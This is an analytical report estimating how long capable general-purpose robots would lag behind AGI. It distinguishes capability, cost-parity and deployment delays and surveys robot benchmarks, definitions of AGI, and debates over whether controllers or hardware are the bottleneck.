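# How long robots would lag behind AGI: first capability, cost parity with workers, and deployment at scale

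## What the robotics lag measures

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, not just at single skills such as chess or translation. But much of the world's work is physical, such as wiring houses, picking fruit and lifting patients out of bed, and software needs a machine to do it. People who forecast AI therefore also ask about the robotics lag, the time capable robots would take to follow AGI. Estimates range from under two years to several decades.

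Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about motors, factories and learning algorithms, and some comes from measuring the lag between different events. Two people who agree on every fact about future robots, including the year each model goes on sale, can still give lags a decade apart if one counts to the first robot that can do a job and the other counts to the day when robots do most of it. They may also count from different dates, since "AGI" has no settled meaning. A lag is undefined until both its start and end events are specified.

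### Arms, humanoids and remote control

Most factory robots today are industrial arms, which are jointed, usually fixed in one place, and repeat a movement that an engineer programmed in advance. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 570,000 of these arms in 2025. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Such an arm can be stronger and more precise than any person but unable to do its job if it is moved one metre.

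A general-purpose robot is one that its owner can move between many physical tasks without re-engineering it for each. It does not have to look human and could be two arms on a wheeled base. A humanoid is any robot with a roughly human body, usually with two arms and two legs, whatever its abilities. Manufacturers built only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and Denain and Rivière think most buyers wanted them for research or marketing because they could do little useful work.

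In teleoperation, a human controls a robot from a distance. Operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s (Binder 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*), and others have since built underwater structures and performed surgery that way. Teleoperation is useful for forecasting because it tests a robot's hardware separately from its software. If a skilled operator can do a job through a robot, the hardware is good enough and only lacks an AI to run it, but if the operator fails, a more capable AI may fail too.

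### Three places to stop counting

The lag between AGI and robots depends on which of three events it is measured to. In electrical work, the first would be a robot wiring a new building from the fuse box to the last socket, even if it costs millions of dollars and engineers stand by the whole time. The second, some years later, would be when a contractor can get the same work from a robot for less than electricians would cost. The third, later still, would be when ten million such robots are at work.

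The robotics lag can be measured as three delays, each starting when AGI arrives. The capability delay ends when robots can do a stated set of physical tasks at a stated reliability, regardless of cost. The cost-parity delay ends when having a robot do an hour's worth of human physical work costs no more than having a worker from a stated group do it. The deployment delay ends when the number of working robots, or their output, passes a stated economic threshold.

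Those definitions depend heavily on the thresholds stated in them. A robot that succeeds with one building in ten has a capability that no insurer would accept. A robot that costs 30 dollars an hour might undercut an electrician in Oslo but not one in Dhaka. Ten million robots would far exceed today's stock of humanoids but would still be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

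For any one set of tasks, cost parity can't come before capability. Deployment usually waits for cost parity, though an army or a nuclear site may buy robots that cost far more than a worker to keep workers out of danger. Deployment at scale also depends on manufacturing. Companies can copy software almost instantly, but they must build each robot from physical components, so, as Denain and Rivière note, production would take time to catch up even if capabilities jumped overnight.

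Binder's forecast supports a lag of almost nothing or of several years, depending on what is measured. He thinks an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot, and that existing hardware is no great obstacle, so the capability delay is very short. But in his model, robot production takes a few years to grow from near zero to tens of millions of units, and the economy's total output takes several years to double.

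### Where the count begins

Early ideas of general machine intelligence included physical skills. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, machines kept struggling to handle objects, and common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks. In her account, the term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

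Definitions from several stages of that drift are still in use. The AI evaluator METR quotes one from 1997 that covers "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Google DeepMind's 2023 framework counts only non-physical tasks, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves unclear whether an electrician's work counts. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd prefers more precise thresholds, and he lists AI that does most important remote work separately from AI that does most important tasks, including those that require robotic manipulation.

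Unless a source defines it differently, AGI from here on means an AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely through a computer. This definition doesn't require physical abilities, so an AI could meet it while general-purpose robots were still clumsy, expensive and rare, which means the lag can be long.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) for an essay contest whose organisers had defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They took this to mean systems already at work on a large scale for under 25 dollars an hour, including computation, a share of the training cost and, where the job needs one, the robot body. This standard, which they call "transformative AGI", excludes an AI just as intelligent as a human if it needs outsized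 computing resources. It also excludes AGI-driven robots that can perform most human labour but cost too much to replace most low-wage workers. They suggest that the world might need to make about 40 million robots a year.

With that starting point, the lag is zero by definition, because AGI doesn't count as achieved until robots are at work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast of a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is therefore very weak evidence about how long robots would trail an AI that does remote work. There would still be a lag before robots reached cost parity with most workers, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deliberately chose a high price, above what about 90% of the world's workers earn. A robot at 24 dollars an hour would meet their standard and still cost more than most of the people it might replace.

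*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett 2020), a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, falls in between. Its criteria, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, include a single demonstration of a robot assembling a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions. An AI that could do every remote job but not this kind of assembly would not qualify, so the question's definition of AGI already includes a small part of the capability delay.

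At the other extreme, some researchers think AGI arrived several years ago. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) cites a 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford, who argued that the language models of the time were general enough to count as AGI.

A hypothetical timeline shows how much this matters. Suppose AI can do all remote work in 2030, a robot first wires a building in 2032, robots become cheaper than electricians in 2036, and ten million robots are at work in 2041. Suppose also that ten million counts as "at scale" and that everything else transformative AGI needs is in place by 2041.

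| Count ends when | AGI came with language models (2023) | AGI does all remote work (2030) | AGI includes cheap robots at scale (2041) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot wires a building (2032) | 9 years | 2 years | −9 years |
| Robots undercut electricians (2036) | 13 years | 6 years | −5 years |
| Ten million robots are at work (2041) | 18 years | 11 years | 0 years |

Nobody in this table disagrees with anybody else about robots.

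Question wording has changed real forecasts by similar margins. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reports two forecasts that AI experts made in 2017. The first was the probability that by 2066 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was above 30% or above 50%, depending on how the surveyors asked. The second was the probability of "full automation of labor" by the same year, which the experts put at 3% or 10%. Carlsmith calls the answers notably inconsistent and gives the exact numbers little weight, which seems right, since they are better evidence of how wording affects forecasts than of what will happen by 2066.

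### In the lab or in the field

*When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?* (Steve Newman, 2023) argues that it is a mistake to expect AGI to arrive on a single date. Newman thinks AGI will have no equivalent of the first nuclear test, which began the nuclear era at 5:29 on a July morning in 1945. The transition he describes starts with a single disembodied intelligence that fills a data centre and barely works, and ends when a factory owner can order a thousand affordable android workers by phone and have them on Monday. He expects this to take years and probably decades. He lists ten attributes that have to improve along the way, five of which bear closely on robots.

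Physicality is the most obvious attribute. Newman asks whether robot bodies and the software to control them exist, and what they can do, from basic tasks in controlled settings to surgery or supervising a daycare playground. Reliability is the assurance that a system will not fail in unusual circumstances. Newman uses self-driving cars to warn that getting from 99% of the job to all of it can take many years, although a 99% solution may already pay if it fails gracefully. Both attributes are part of the capability delay.

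According to Newman, a human-level AI would be a laboratory curiosity at 1,000 dollars an hour and would transform the economy at 1 dollar an hour. At 2023 rates of progress, that fall in cost would take about six years. The computation a dollar buys was growing by about 27% a year, and AI algorithms were doubling in efficiency every nine months. Together, these trends reduce the cost by roughly a factor of ten every two years (1.6 from hardware, 6.3 from algorithms). They lower the cost of a robot's computation but not of its physical parts, such as gearboxes.

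Availability means having enough chips and robot chassis for a thousand AGIs, or a million, or a billion. Newman separates it from cost because when buyers want more machines than exist, the price rises whatever the machines cost to make. This matters a good deal for robots, since one that costs 5 dollars an hour to own and run might rent for 40 during a shortage. Adoption comes last, and covers regulators, wary customers and inertia. Newman notes that many industries still relied on fax machines in 2023, so firms may not switch from people to robots as soon as they can. Availability and adoption both contribute to the deployment delay.

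Newman advises forecasting the whole rollout and then picking the point in it that is relevant to a particular concern. A few expert-level AIs in one laboratory might be enough to design a bioweapon, but massive change across the economy would take many millions of them, probably with robot bodies.

Binder gives slow adoption less weight. He argues that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that next to this uncertainty "a few years of diffusion is a rounding error". That is fair for predicting the calendar year in which robots transform the economy, but not for estimating the lag. The lag is measured from AGI's arrival, so it doesn't include the twenty years of uncertainty about that date, and the few years of diffusion may make up most of it.

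### Lags below zero

Under the remote-work definition, AGI had not arrived by late 2026, so the robotics lag had not begun. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September, but *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that he gave no definition or test. Hong, Burnham and Bye tested leading models on real tasks from their own office, and the best scored 65% on average (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). None of the six models in a later round met the standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

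Robots already deliver food in several cities, move goods around warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure, according to Rivière and Denain. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks and stows items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and roboticists put the reliability of such warehouse systems above 99%. The capability delay for these tasks is negative because robots could do them before AGI, and for repetitive welding it is negative by decades.

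However, a negative lag on one task is weak evidence about the next one. Vulcan works in a zone without people and can barely move from its spot. Most robots in demonstrations were specially trained for one task in one setting, and Rivière and Denain regard transfer to new objects, places and tasks as the main bottleneck. The closest they found to flat-pack furniture assembly was a robot that held the planks in position while a person drove in the screws.

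## What counts as robots being able to do human physical work

The capability delay ends when robots can do a specified set of tasks, and small changes to that set, such as which laundry the robots must fold, move the date a long way. In one 24-hour run, a robot from DYNA folded more than 850 napkins at about 60% of human speed, with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. A robot from Physical Intelligence, a company that trains AI models to control robots, folds T-shirts and shorts successfully 95% of the time but jeans only 75% of the time, and it takes at least ten times as long as a person to fold the jeans. No robot yet folds a household's full range of clothes commercially. A forecaster could use these figures, which come from Rivière and Denain's survey for Epoch AI, to say either that robots can already fold laundry or that nobody knows when they will.

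A definition of capability must specify which tasks count and how reliably and quickly the robot must do them. It must also specify whether the robot has to handle objects and places that were not in its training (roboticists call this transfer), and whether it has to work in existing workplaces or in ones rebuilt to suit it.

### Epoch AI's ratings

The survey, from February 2026, rates 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. Rivière and Denain picked tasks that matter economically, that use skills with other applications, and that robots had attempted often enough to judge. For each task they took whichever robot did best, whatever its shape, and looked at its reliability, speed, cost and transfer. They excluded robots that follow a script or have a human operator. Epoch AI's scale has five stages:

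1. Early research stage: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. Significant limits in lab: individual skills work, but under severe constraints.
3. Validated in lab: most of the necessary abilities work fairly reliably in controlled settings.
4. Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, within a small area or a narrow scope.
5. Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

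| Task | Stage | Reliability | Speed | Transfer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking | Production deployment | Above 99% | Close to human | Many kinds of item, in one kind of workplace |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | About 95% | A quarter of human speed | None |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts, 75% on jeans | A fifth of human speed on towels, a tenth or less on jeans | 50 new items in a new home |
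| Inserting keys and other small objects | Significant limits in lab | Often low or unclear | A third to a fifth of human speed | None |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research stage | No full attempt | No full attempt | None |

Eleven of the 14 tasks involve handling objects, and robots were doing only one of those, warehouse picking, outside the laboratory. The other three are navigation tasks, and robots were doing all of them outside the laboratory, at least in part. Navigation requires less precision, since a robot can be 10 cm off course when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass.

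The survey rates the best robot for each task, so its ratings don't describe any single machine. For example, the arm that picks warehouse stock can't fold a shirt. One general-purpose robot that can do all 14 tasks will take longer to arrive than the ratings suggest.

### How reliable and how fast

A robot that handles 95% of packages correctly can still fail often at longer jobs, because errors accumulate. If a job has ten steps and the robot can't undo a mistake, 95% reliability at each step gives it a 60% chance of finishing. At 99% per step, the chance is 90% for ten steps but only about 60% for fifty.

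This arithmetic changes if a robot can recover from its mistakes. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoids, showed an hour of uncut video of its robot sorting packages, in which the robot occasionally fumbled but recovered without a long stoppage. Some cooking mistakes, such as overcooking a steak, can't be undone. The roboticist Jonathan Roberts thinks the hardest part of a household task for a robot is recognising that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next.

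For now, people often step in when robots make mistakes. One company that packs warehouse orders with Physical Intelligence's models keeps a team that helps the robots remotely. A laundry robot running one of the same models worked on its own 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). A definition that allows such help gives a much earlier date than one that requires robots to work alone, so any definition should state how much help it allows.

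Epoch AI regards speed as a smaller obstacle. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but they can work 20 hours a day. That makes up only part of the difference, because at those speeds a robot does two to seven hours of human work in that time. Speed matters less in a home, where a robot that takes half an hour to fold the washing still saves its owner the work.

### Why transfer is the main gap

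A robot's success at one task counts for more if the skill transfers to other tasks and settings. A robot that has learned one task in one setting is too narrow for most human jobs and often worse than ordinary automation at the rest. For example, Physical Intelligence has shown a robot unlocking a door with a key. The robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which led Rivière and Denain to suspect that it had trained on that particular lock. A robot that could open only one lock, however reliably, would be little use to a caretaker who opens fifty different doors. If a factory needed the same key turned in the same lock all day, an engineer could build a simpler machine to do it.

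Warehouses avoid the problem of changing surroundings because their owners can design the building around the robot and keep the layout stable. Homes change whenever someone buys a new duvet or moves a table, and construction sites change every day.

Some kinds of transfer are also harder than others. Physical Intelligence's robots have wiped counters and put things away in homes they hadn't trained in. But when Epoch AI reviewed kitchen cleaning, nobody had tested whether robots could handle both fresh and dried-on food, or both empty and nearly full dishwashers. New tasks are harder still. The survey's cooking test requires a robot that can make spaghetti bolognese to learn carbonara from fewer than ten demonstrations, and no robot had attempted anything similar.

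The roboticist Benjie Holson estimates in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much training data, which turns days of collection into weeks or months. At that rate, a company could not build a general-purpose robot by collecting data one task at a time, so progress depends heavily on whether broad training in advance reduces the data that each new task needs.

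### Robot results from late 2026

In September 2026, Figure tested a new model, Helix 2.5, by having its robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 rented San Francisco Bay Area homes they had never entered. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed 56% of the trials. A comparison model that skipped the initial training on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour completed 9%.

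The Chinese news report *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (腾讯科技) says that a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test, and that a single safety intervention by a person meant failure. It also says that only the homes and objects were new to the robots, because Figure had already trained them on all three chores elsewhere. The robots were also slow at some of the work, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in a demonstration described in *Figure新模型来了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 智东西.

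Chris Paxton's *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (2026) describes several models from other companies that can now attempt a new task after a single demonstration, without retraining. One is Generalist's GEN-1.5. In a third Chinese report, 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then swapped the brush for a banana, and the robot swept with that. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto it with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl, which nobody had taught it to do.

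This is the most direct progress on transfer so far, but the demonstrations last only 3 to 12 seconds. Generalist compares them to reminding the model of something it almost knows how to do, so they may not help much with skills it lacks altogether. Commercial practice also lags behind this research. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service for outside developers, but customers still have to upload their own data and fine-tune the model for each application.

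None of these results clearly moves a task up a stage on Epoch AI's scale. Laundry and tidying stay at "validated in lab", because 44% of Figure's attempts failed and a test in rented houses isn't a deployment. Furniture assembly stays at the lowest stage, because sweeping up blocks doesn't show that a robot can build a dressing table. But speed has improved in some cases, and the evidence for transfer to new homes is much stronger than it was in February. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids resetting a bedroom together in two minutes.

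Robots could soon reach the next stage, pilot deployment, for household chores if the definition includes robots that are only partly autonomous. 1X planned to start delivering its $20,000 NEO humanoid to American homes in 2026. Salvador notes that owners can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks.

### Holson's two sets of tasks

The easiest milestone is a single success on video. In September 2025, Holson set roboticists 15 everyday tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. The tasks ranged from opening a door with a round knob to hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. A robot had to do a task autonomously, in one uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had when he did it himself.

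He expected the hardest tasks to take a year to a year and a half. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks in about three months, by Scientific American's count. The 11 seem to include peeling an orange, which the robot did with a metal tool. Using the tool broke the rules, and the company didn't claim the task as a success.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives the details behind the videos. The company fine-tuned its existing model with under nine hours of data for most tasks. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average and got 72% of the way through a typical attempt. When the company fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no prior training on robot data, it never completed a task and got 9% of the way. A model with broad physical training can therefore achieve a one-off success with little additional data, but a robot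 that fails half the time is well short of a useful worker.

When Holson posted his second set, four tasks from the first were still unsolved: the self-closing push door, the dress shirt, peeling an orange without a tool, and the one-handed version of the key task. In April 2026, a robot from the Chinese company Robotera peeled an orange without a tool, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's had with one, according to gmt8press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). It also beat the earlier times for unlocking a door and turning a sock inside out. Based on those results, the shirt, the push door and perhaps the one-handed key task are still unsolved.

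The second set, in Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, is much harder. Robots must catch a thrown egg, hammer a nail flush with the wood, open a granola bar and put a cover on a duvet, for which they get 46 minutes. Binder described the set as still undone in 2026. Figure's robots have come close to one of the easier tasks, making a bed, but Figure's test covered only the pillows and the quilt, while Holson's task also includes the sheets.

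Beijing's humanoid games in August showed a similar split between running and practical work. The fastest robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, nearly a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, according to OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that the humanoids struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails.

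The first round led Holson to shorten his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. He hasn't shortened it further because a robot that succeeds in a video might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

### Existing workplaces or redesigned ones

Companies can also bring the date forward by changing the workplace. In a ten-month pilot at BMW's South Carolina plant in 2025, a Figure humanoid positioned more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding over about 1,250 hours. Salvador notes that BMW added safety barriers and partitions for the pilot and improved the factory's 5G coverage. A definition that requires robots to work in unmodified factories would exclude this pilot.

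The usual argument for humanoids, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes in his account of the current hype, is that a machine shaped like a person can work as people do in places built for people. If that is true, redesigning those places for robots matters less. If not, redesign shortens the capability delay but lengthens the deployment delay, because someone has to rebuild each place before robots can start work there. That tradeoff is reasonable for a new factory but poor for a hundred million existing homes.

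### The tasks needed to make more machines

If the milestone is "all human physical tasks", robots reach it only when they can do the hardest one. Some forecasters care about a smaller set of tasks. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, and that loop doesn't require robots to do tasks like cutting hair.

Binder has estimated which industries a robot economy would need to reproduce itself. He starts with the US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and replaces the human labour with robots and computer chips. In the resulting economy, construction, machinery, electrical equipment and computers dominate, while most services and consumer goods almost disappear, including the work of waiters, babysitters, doctors and lawyers.

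He then splits the remaining jobs into activities using O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves, and weights each activity by the number of people who do it. Manual work makes up 33% of the total. The last three rows below divide that 33% using his estimates of how much of it happens in factories, outdoors, and in maintenance and repair.

| Kind of work | Share of labour | How machines could do it |
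|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible remotely | About 53% | AI without a body |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | Sensors and an AI in place of the driver |
| Reading instruments and inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, or drones that carry them |
| Manual work in factories | About 16.5% | Robot arms, simple grippers and wheeled carriers |
| Manual work outdoors | About 10.5% | Rugged mobile machines, many of which don't exist yet |
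| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | About 6% | Roughly humanoid robots, or equipment with replaceable modules |

About a third of the labour in Binder's machine-making economy needs hands, and half of that third is in factories, where the owner controls the surroundings. He guesses that if AGI were available to run the machines, only a few percent of the tasks could not be automated today.

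The shares are more reliable than the guess. They measure how much of the work is manual, not how difficult it is, and one O*NET activity can cover both easy and very difficult installations. Binder says he did not grade the construction tasks individually but judged them feasible because the work is coarse and the pieces are large. Epoch AI gives more weight to the site, and considers construction much harder to automate than warehouse work because the surroundings are unstructured and keep changing.

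Robots could, however, reach a production milestone while still failing at some tasks. Binder points out that if robots cut the labour needed for a given amount of construction to a tenth, the existing workforce could support ten times as much building. People would do the tasks that robots can't. They would still need meals, doctors and nurseries, but those services already exist and wouldn't have to grow tenfold along with the factories. A milestone that requires robots to do "all tasks" could remain unmet even in a world with ten times the industrial output.

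### Childcare, wire harnesses and blind repair

The two milestones come apart most clearly on work that robots find especially hard.

| Work | All human tasks | Production in existing plants | Production in new plants laid out for robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare | Delays the date | No effect | No effect |
| Wire harnesses | Delay the date | Delay it only if people can't help | The same, unless designers simplify the wiring |
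| Repair by touch | Delays the date | Delays it only if people can't help | Mostly avoidable |

Childcare could delay full automation for a long time. A robot that looks after a toddler has to be safe at close range. Holson notes in Scientific American that a two-legged robot needs fast, forceful movements to keep its balance and falls over if it loses power, so he favours wheels. The nearest evidence is about care for older people. Salvador cites a 2025 review of 41 studies that found benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about safety and usability. The studies don't show that the humanoids now on sale can safely give personal care. Care work doesn't affect the production date, because robots can build more robots without it.

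Production clearly includes making wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that run through cars and other machines. Machines can cut, strip, crimp and tape the wires, but according to Binder none can route a whole harness, because cables are floppy and almost every variant is different. The Chinese battery maker CATL does use humanoids to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, with 99% reliability at human speed, according to company figures reported by Epoch AI. But plugging in a cable is much simpler than laying out dozens of them, so a definition that includes production without any human labour may not be met until robots can make harnesses, even if they can cook dinner sooner.

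Some repairs have to be done by touch, for example when a connector is behind a flange or a bolt is deep inside a cabinet. The closest task in Epoch AI's survey is connecting the cables inside a PC case, which no robot had attempted in full. One robot inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, but the connectors were in the open and each took 27 seconds. Touch sensing is improving. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes cameras in the robot's palms and touch sensors in its fingertips. VnExpress' *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* reports that the robot took single pills out of an organiser when its view was blocked, although a pill organiser is far easier to work in than the back of a machine.

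New factories could avoid most of these repairs. Airlines and data centres already swap a failed module for a spare and repair it on a bench, and a plant built for robots could do the same with most of its equipment. Old houses would still need repairs in place, and an electrician who feels for a cable inside a wall may be among the last workers a robot can replace. That would delay the "all human tasks" milestone for years but barely affect how fast robots could build more robots.

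## Whether AGI would close the capability gap quickly

If AGI arrived tomorrow, it could replace today's robot software within days, but robots would still have the same motors, fingers and sensors. The capability delay therefore depends on how much of today's clumsiness comes from the controller, the software that decides how a robot moves, and how much comes from the body.

Binder thinks nearly all of it comes from the controller. His argument for a short delay has three premises:

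1. An AI that can do all remote work can learn to control machines.
2. Existing bodies, or ones that ordinary engineering could produce, are good enough for most physical tasks.
3. Engineers can design away much of the remaining work, and people can do the rest.

He also separates the time it takes to find out which machines to build from the time it takes to build enough of them. All three premises are about the first delay, so the fact that the world has very few robots doesn't count against them.

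### Could a remote-work AI run a robot?

This premise is partly true by definition. People teleoperate robots through a computer, so an AI that couldn't do so couldn't do all remote work. A narrower definition of AGI could exclude teleoperation, but Binder thinks other remote jobs already require real-time control, spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects will move. He compares the AI to a person operating an unfamiliar machine, who becomes passable within hours and proficient within months.

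Recent experiments support him. In *VIA*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026) connected ordinary coding agents, with no robot training, to a robot arm. The agent moves a virtual gripper drawn over the camera image, checks where it would end up, and sends the real gripper there. On six simulated tabletop tasks, such as opening a drawer and fitting a square nut onto a peg, success rose from 38% to 73% to 100% as the researchers switched to stronger OpenAI models. The arm stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from the controller.

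*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) examined how such agents fail. GPT-6 Astra attempted 12 sets of simulated and real tasks, stating what each movement was meant to achieve, and then judged the results itself. Only 0.2% of the failed movements involved the wrong object, category or order. Grasping was the most common problem overall, and aligning parts was the most common in tight-fitting work. The 0.2% somewhat understates planning errors, because it counts only movements that contradicted the model's stated intention and so misses bad plans carried out faithfully. But the model could evidently identify what it was reaching for, and it later recovered from 58% of the failures.

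These agents are slow, however. Hu and colleagues allowed an hour for most attempts, although successful ones usually took far less. That is fast enough to open a drawer but not to catch a glass as it slips. Those on Binder's side of the argument concede that large models can't run a control loop that fast themselves. The usual solution is for a large model to make the decisions and a small, fast one to control the movements, as Figure and Physical Intelligence already do. Large models can also write ordinary code to do the fast control. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), coding agents write, test and revise a collection of robot tools, and a model chooses among them as the robot works. *CaP-X* (2026) reports that agents that write robot programs came close to human reliability on several tasks without extra training.

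Learned controllers also need practice data, which takes a lot of work to collect. Physical Intelligence used 176 successful demonstrations, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. An AGI might get around this by having a fleet of robot arms try millions of grasps, since each grasp lasts only a second or two.

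That works only if the arms record the right data. Scott Kuindersma, a roboticist who recently left Boston Dynamics, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that videos and human demonstrations lack many of the signals needed to control force. An AGI would have to gather those signals from robots with touch sensors or from very accurate simulations of contact, and nobody knows how long that would take.

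Another worry is know-how that nobody has written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Ajeya Cotra of METR replies that companies will already have trained AI on such work because it is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Remote jobs also involve unwritten know-how, so an AI that couldn't pick it up wouldn't meet the definition of AGI.

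### Whether existing bodies are good enough

Much of the evidence that existing robot bodies can do skilled work comes from people controlling crude hardware remotely. In one newspaper's test of 1X's NEO, a remote operator in a virtual-reality headset used the robot to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from the fridge and fold laundry. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a 2024 event, and Understanding AI concludes that people were probably controlling them, which suggests the hardware was capable of tending a bar even though the software wasn't.

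Binder also points to amputees who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers moved by a cable and no sense of touch. Mittens are a milder handicap, and most chores are still possible in them, though slow and awkward. Engineers can also bolt a welding torch or screwdriver straight onto a robot's arm, so that the job no longer needs a hand.

Some roboticists agree. Russ Tedrake of MIT told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person operates it, and that people who blame it are making excuses. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* attributes the scarcity of general-purpose robots to a lack of physical intuition rather than a lack of hardware. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra leans towards the view that humanoids are not yet useful because they have bad brains rather than bad bodies, though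 she regards the quality of robot hands as an open question. She thinks brains were also the bigger obstacle for self-driving cars.

### Brooks on touch

Brooks makes the best-known case against today's humanoids in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 mechanoreceptors, nerve endings that respond to pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons register stretch and force. According to Brooks, nobody has built the level of touch sensing that robots will need, even in a laboratory.

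Brooks's main argument is that companies training robots on video are collecting the wrong data, and that collecting more of it won't help. AI became good at speech, image labelling and language by training on huge amounts of data, but in each case engineers had first put the data into a form that kept what mattered. Speech recognition, for example, relied on signal processing that telephone engineers had developed so that a distant listener could understand a caller. There is no such tradition for touch, and nobody has a good way to record it, store it and play it back.

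He illustrates the importance of touch with two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match she has dropped, and takes about four times as long.

People who think robot hands are good enough cite numb fingertips too, because people with numb fingertips can still pick up and hold things. Both sides describe the effect correctly. The woman did light the match, and taking four times as long would be well within the time limit for Holson's first set of tasks, but it would not be acceptable on an assembly line.

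Brooks's claim is also narrower than people often suggest. He disputes that humanoids will step into existing jobs without any change to the workplace. One reader replied that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is far from what factory work or nursing requires, and that people without arms can't do factory jobs "without restructuring them". Binder proposes this kind of restructuring. Brooks told another reader that he was ruling out learning from ordinary cameras, but not from other kinds of sensor.

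He expects profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. But he bases that on how long robot technology has usually taken to get from the laboratory into products with human researchers doing the work. It isn't a forecast of what would happen after AGI.

His objection is strongest on force. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT told Quanta Magazine that doing everyday tasks at human speed means controlling forces. A robot can avoid the problem by moving slowly, and many impressive systems do. The example of split-hook users doesn't answer this objection, because they have lost the feeling in their fingers but can still feel through the arm and shoulder how hard they are pulling. Most of the roboticists in the article expect to need better hardware as well as better software, including touch sensors and hands that are strong, light and springy. None thinks this requires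 a breakthrough in materials, so it sounds like the ordinary engineering that the premise allows for, and some of it is under way. The British research agency ARIA (2026) describes an electronic skin that fits more than 80% of grippers and can hold ice without dropping it.

### Bodies that wear out

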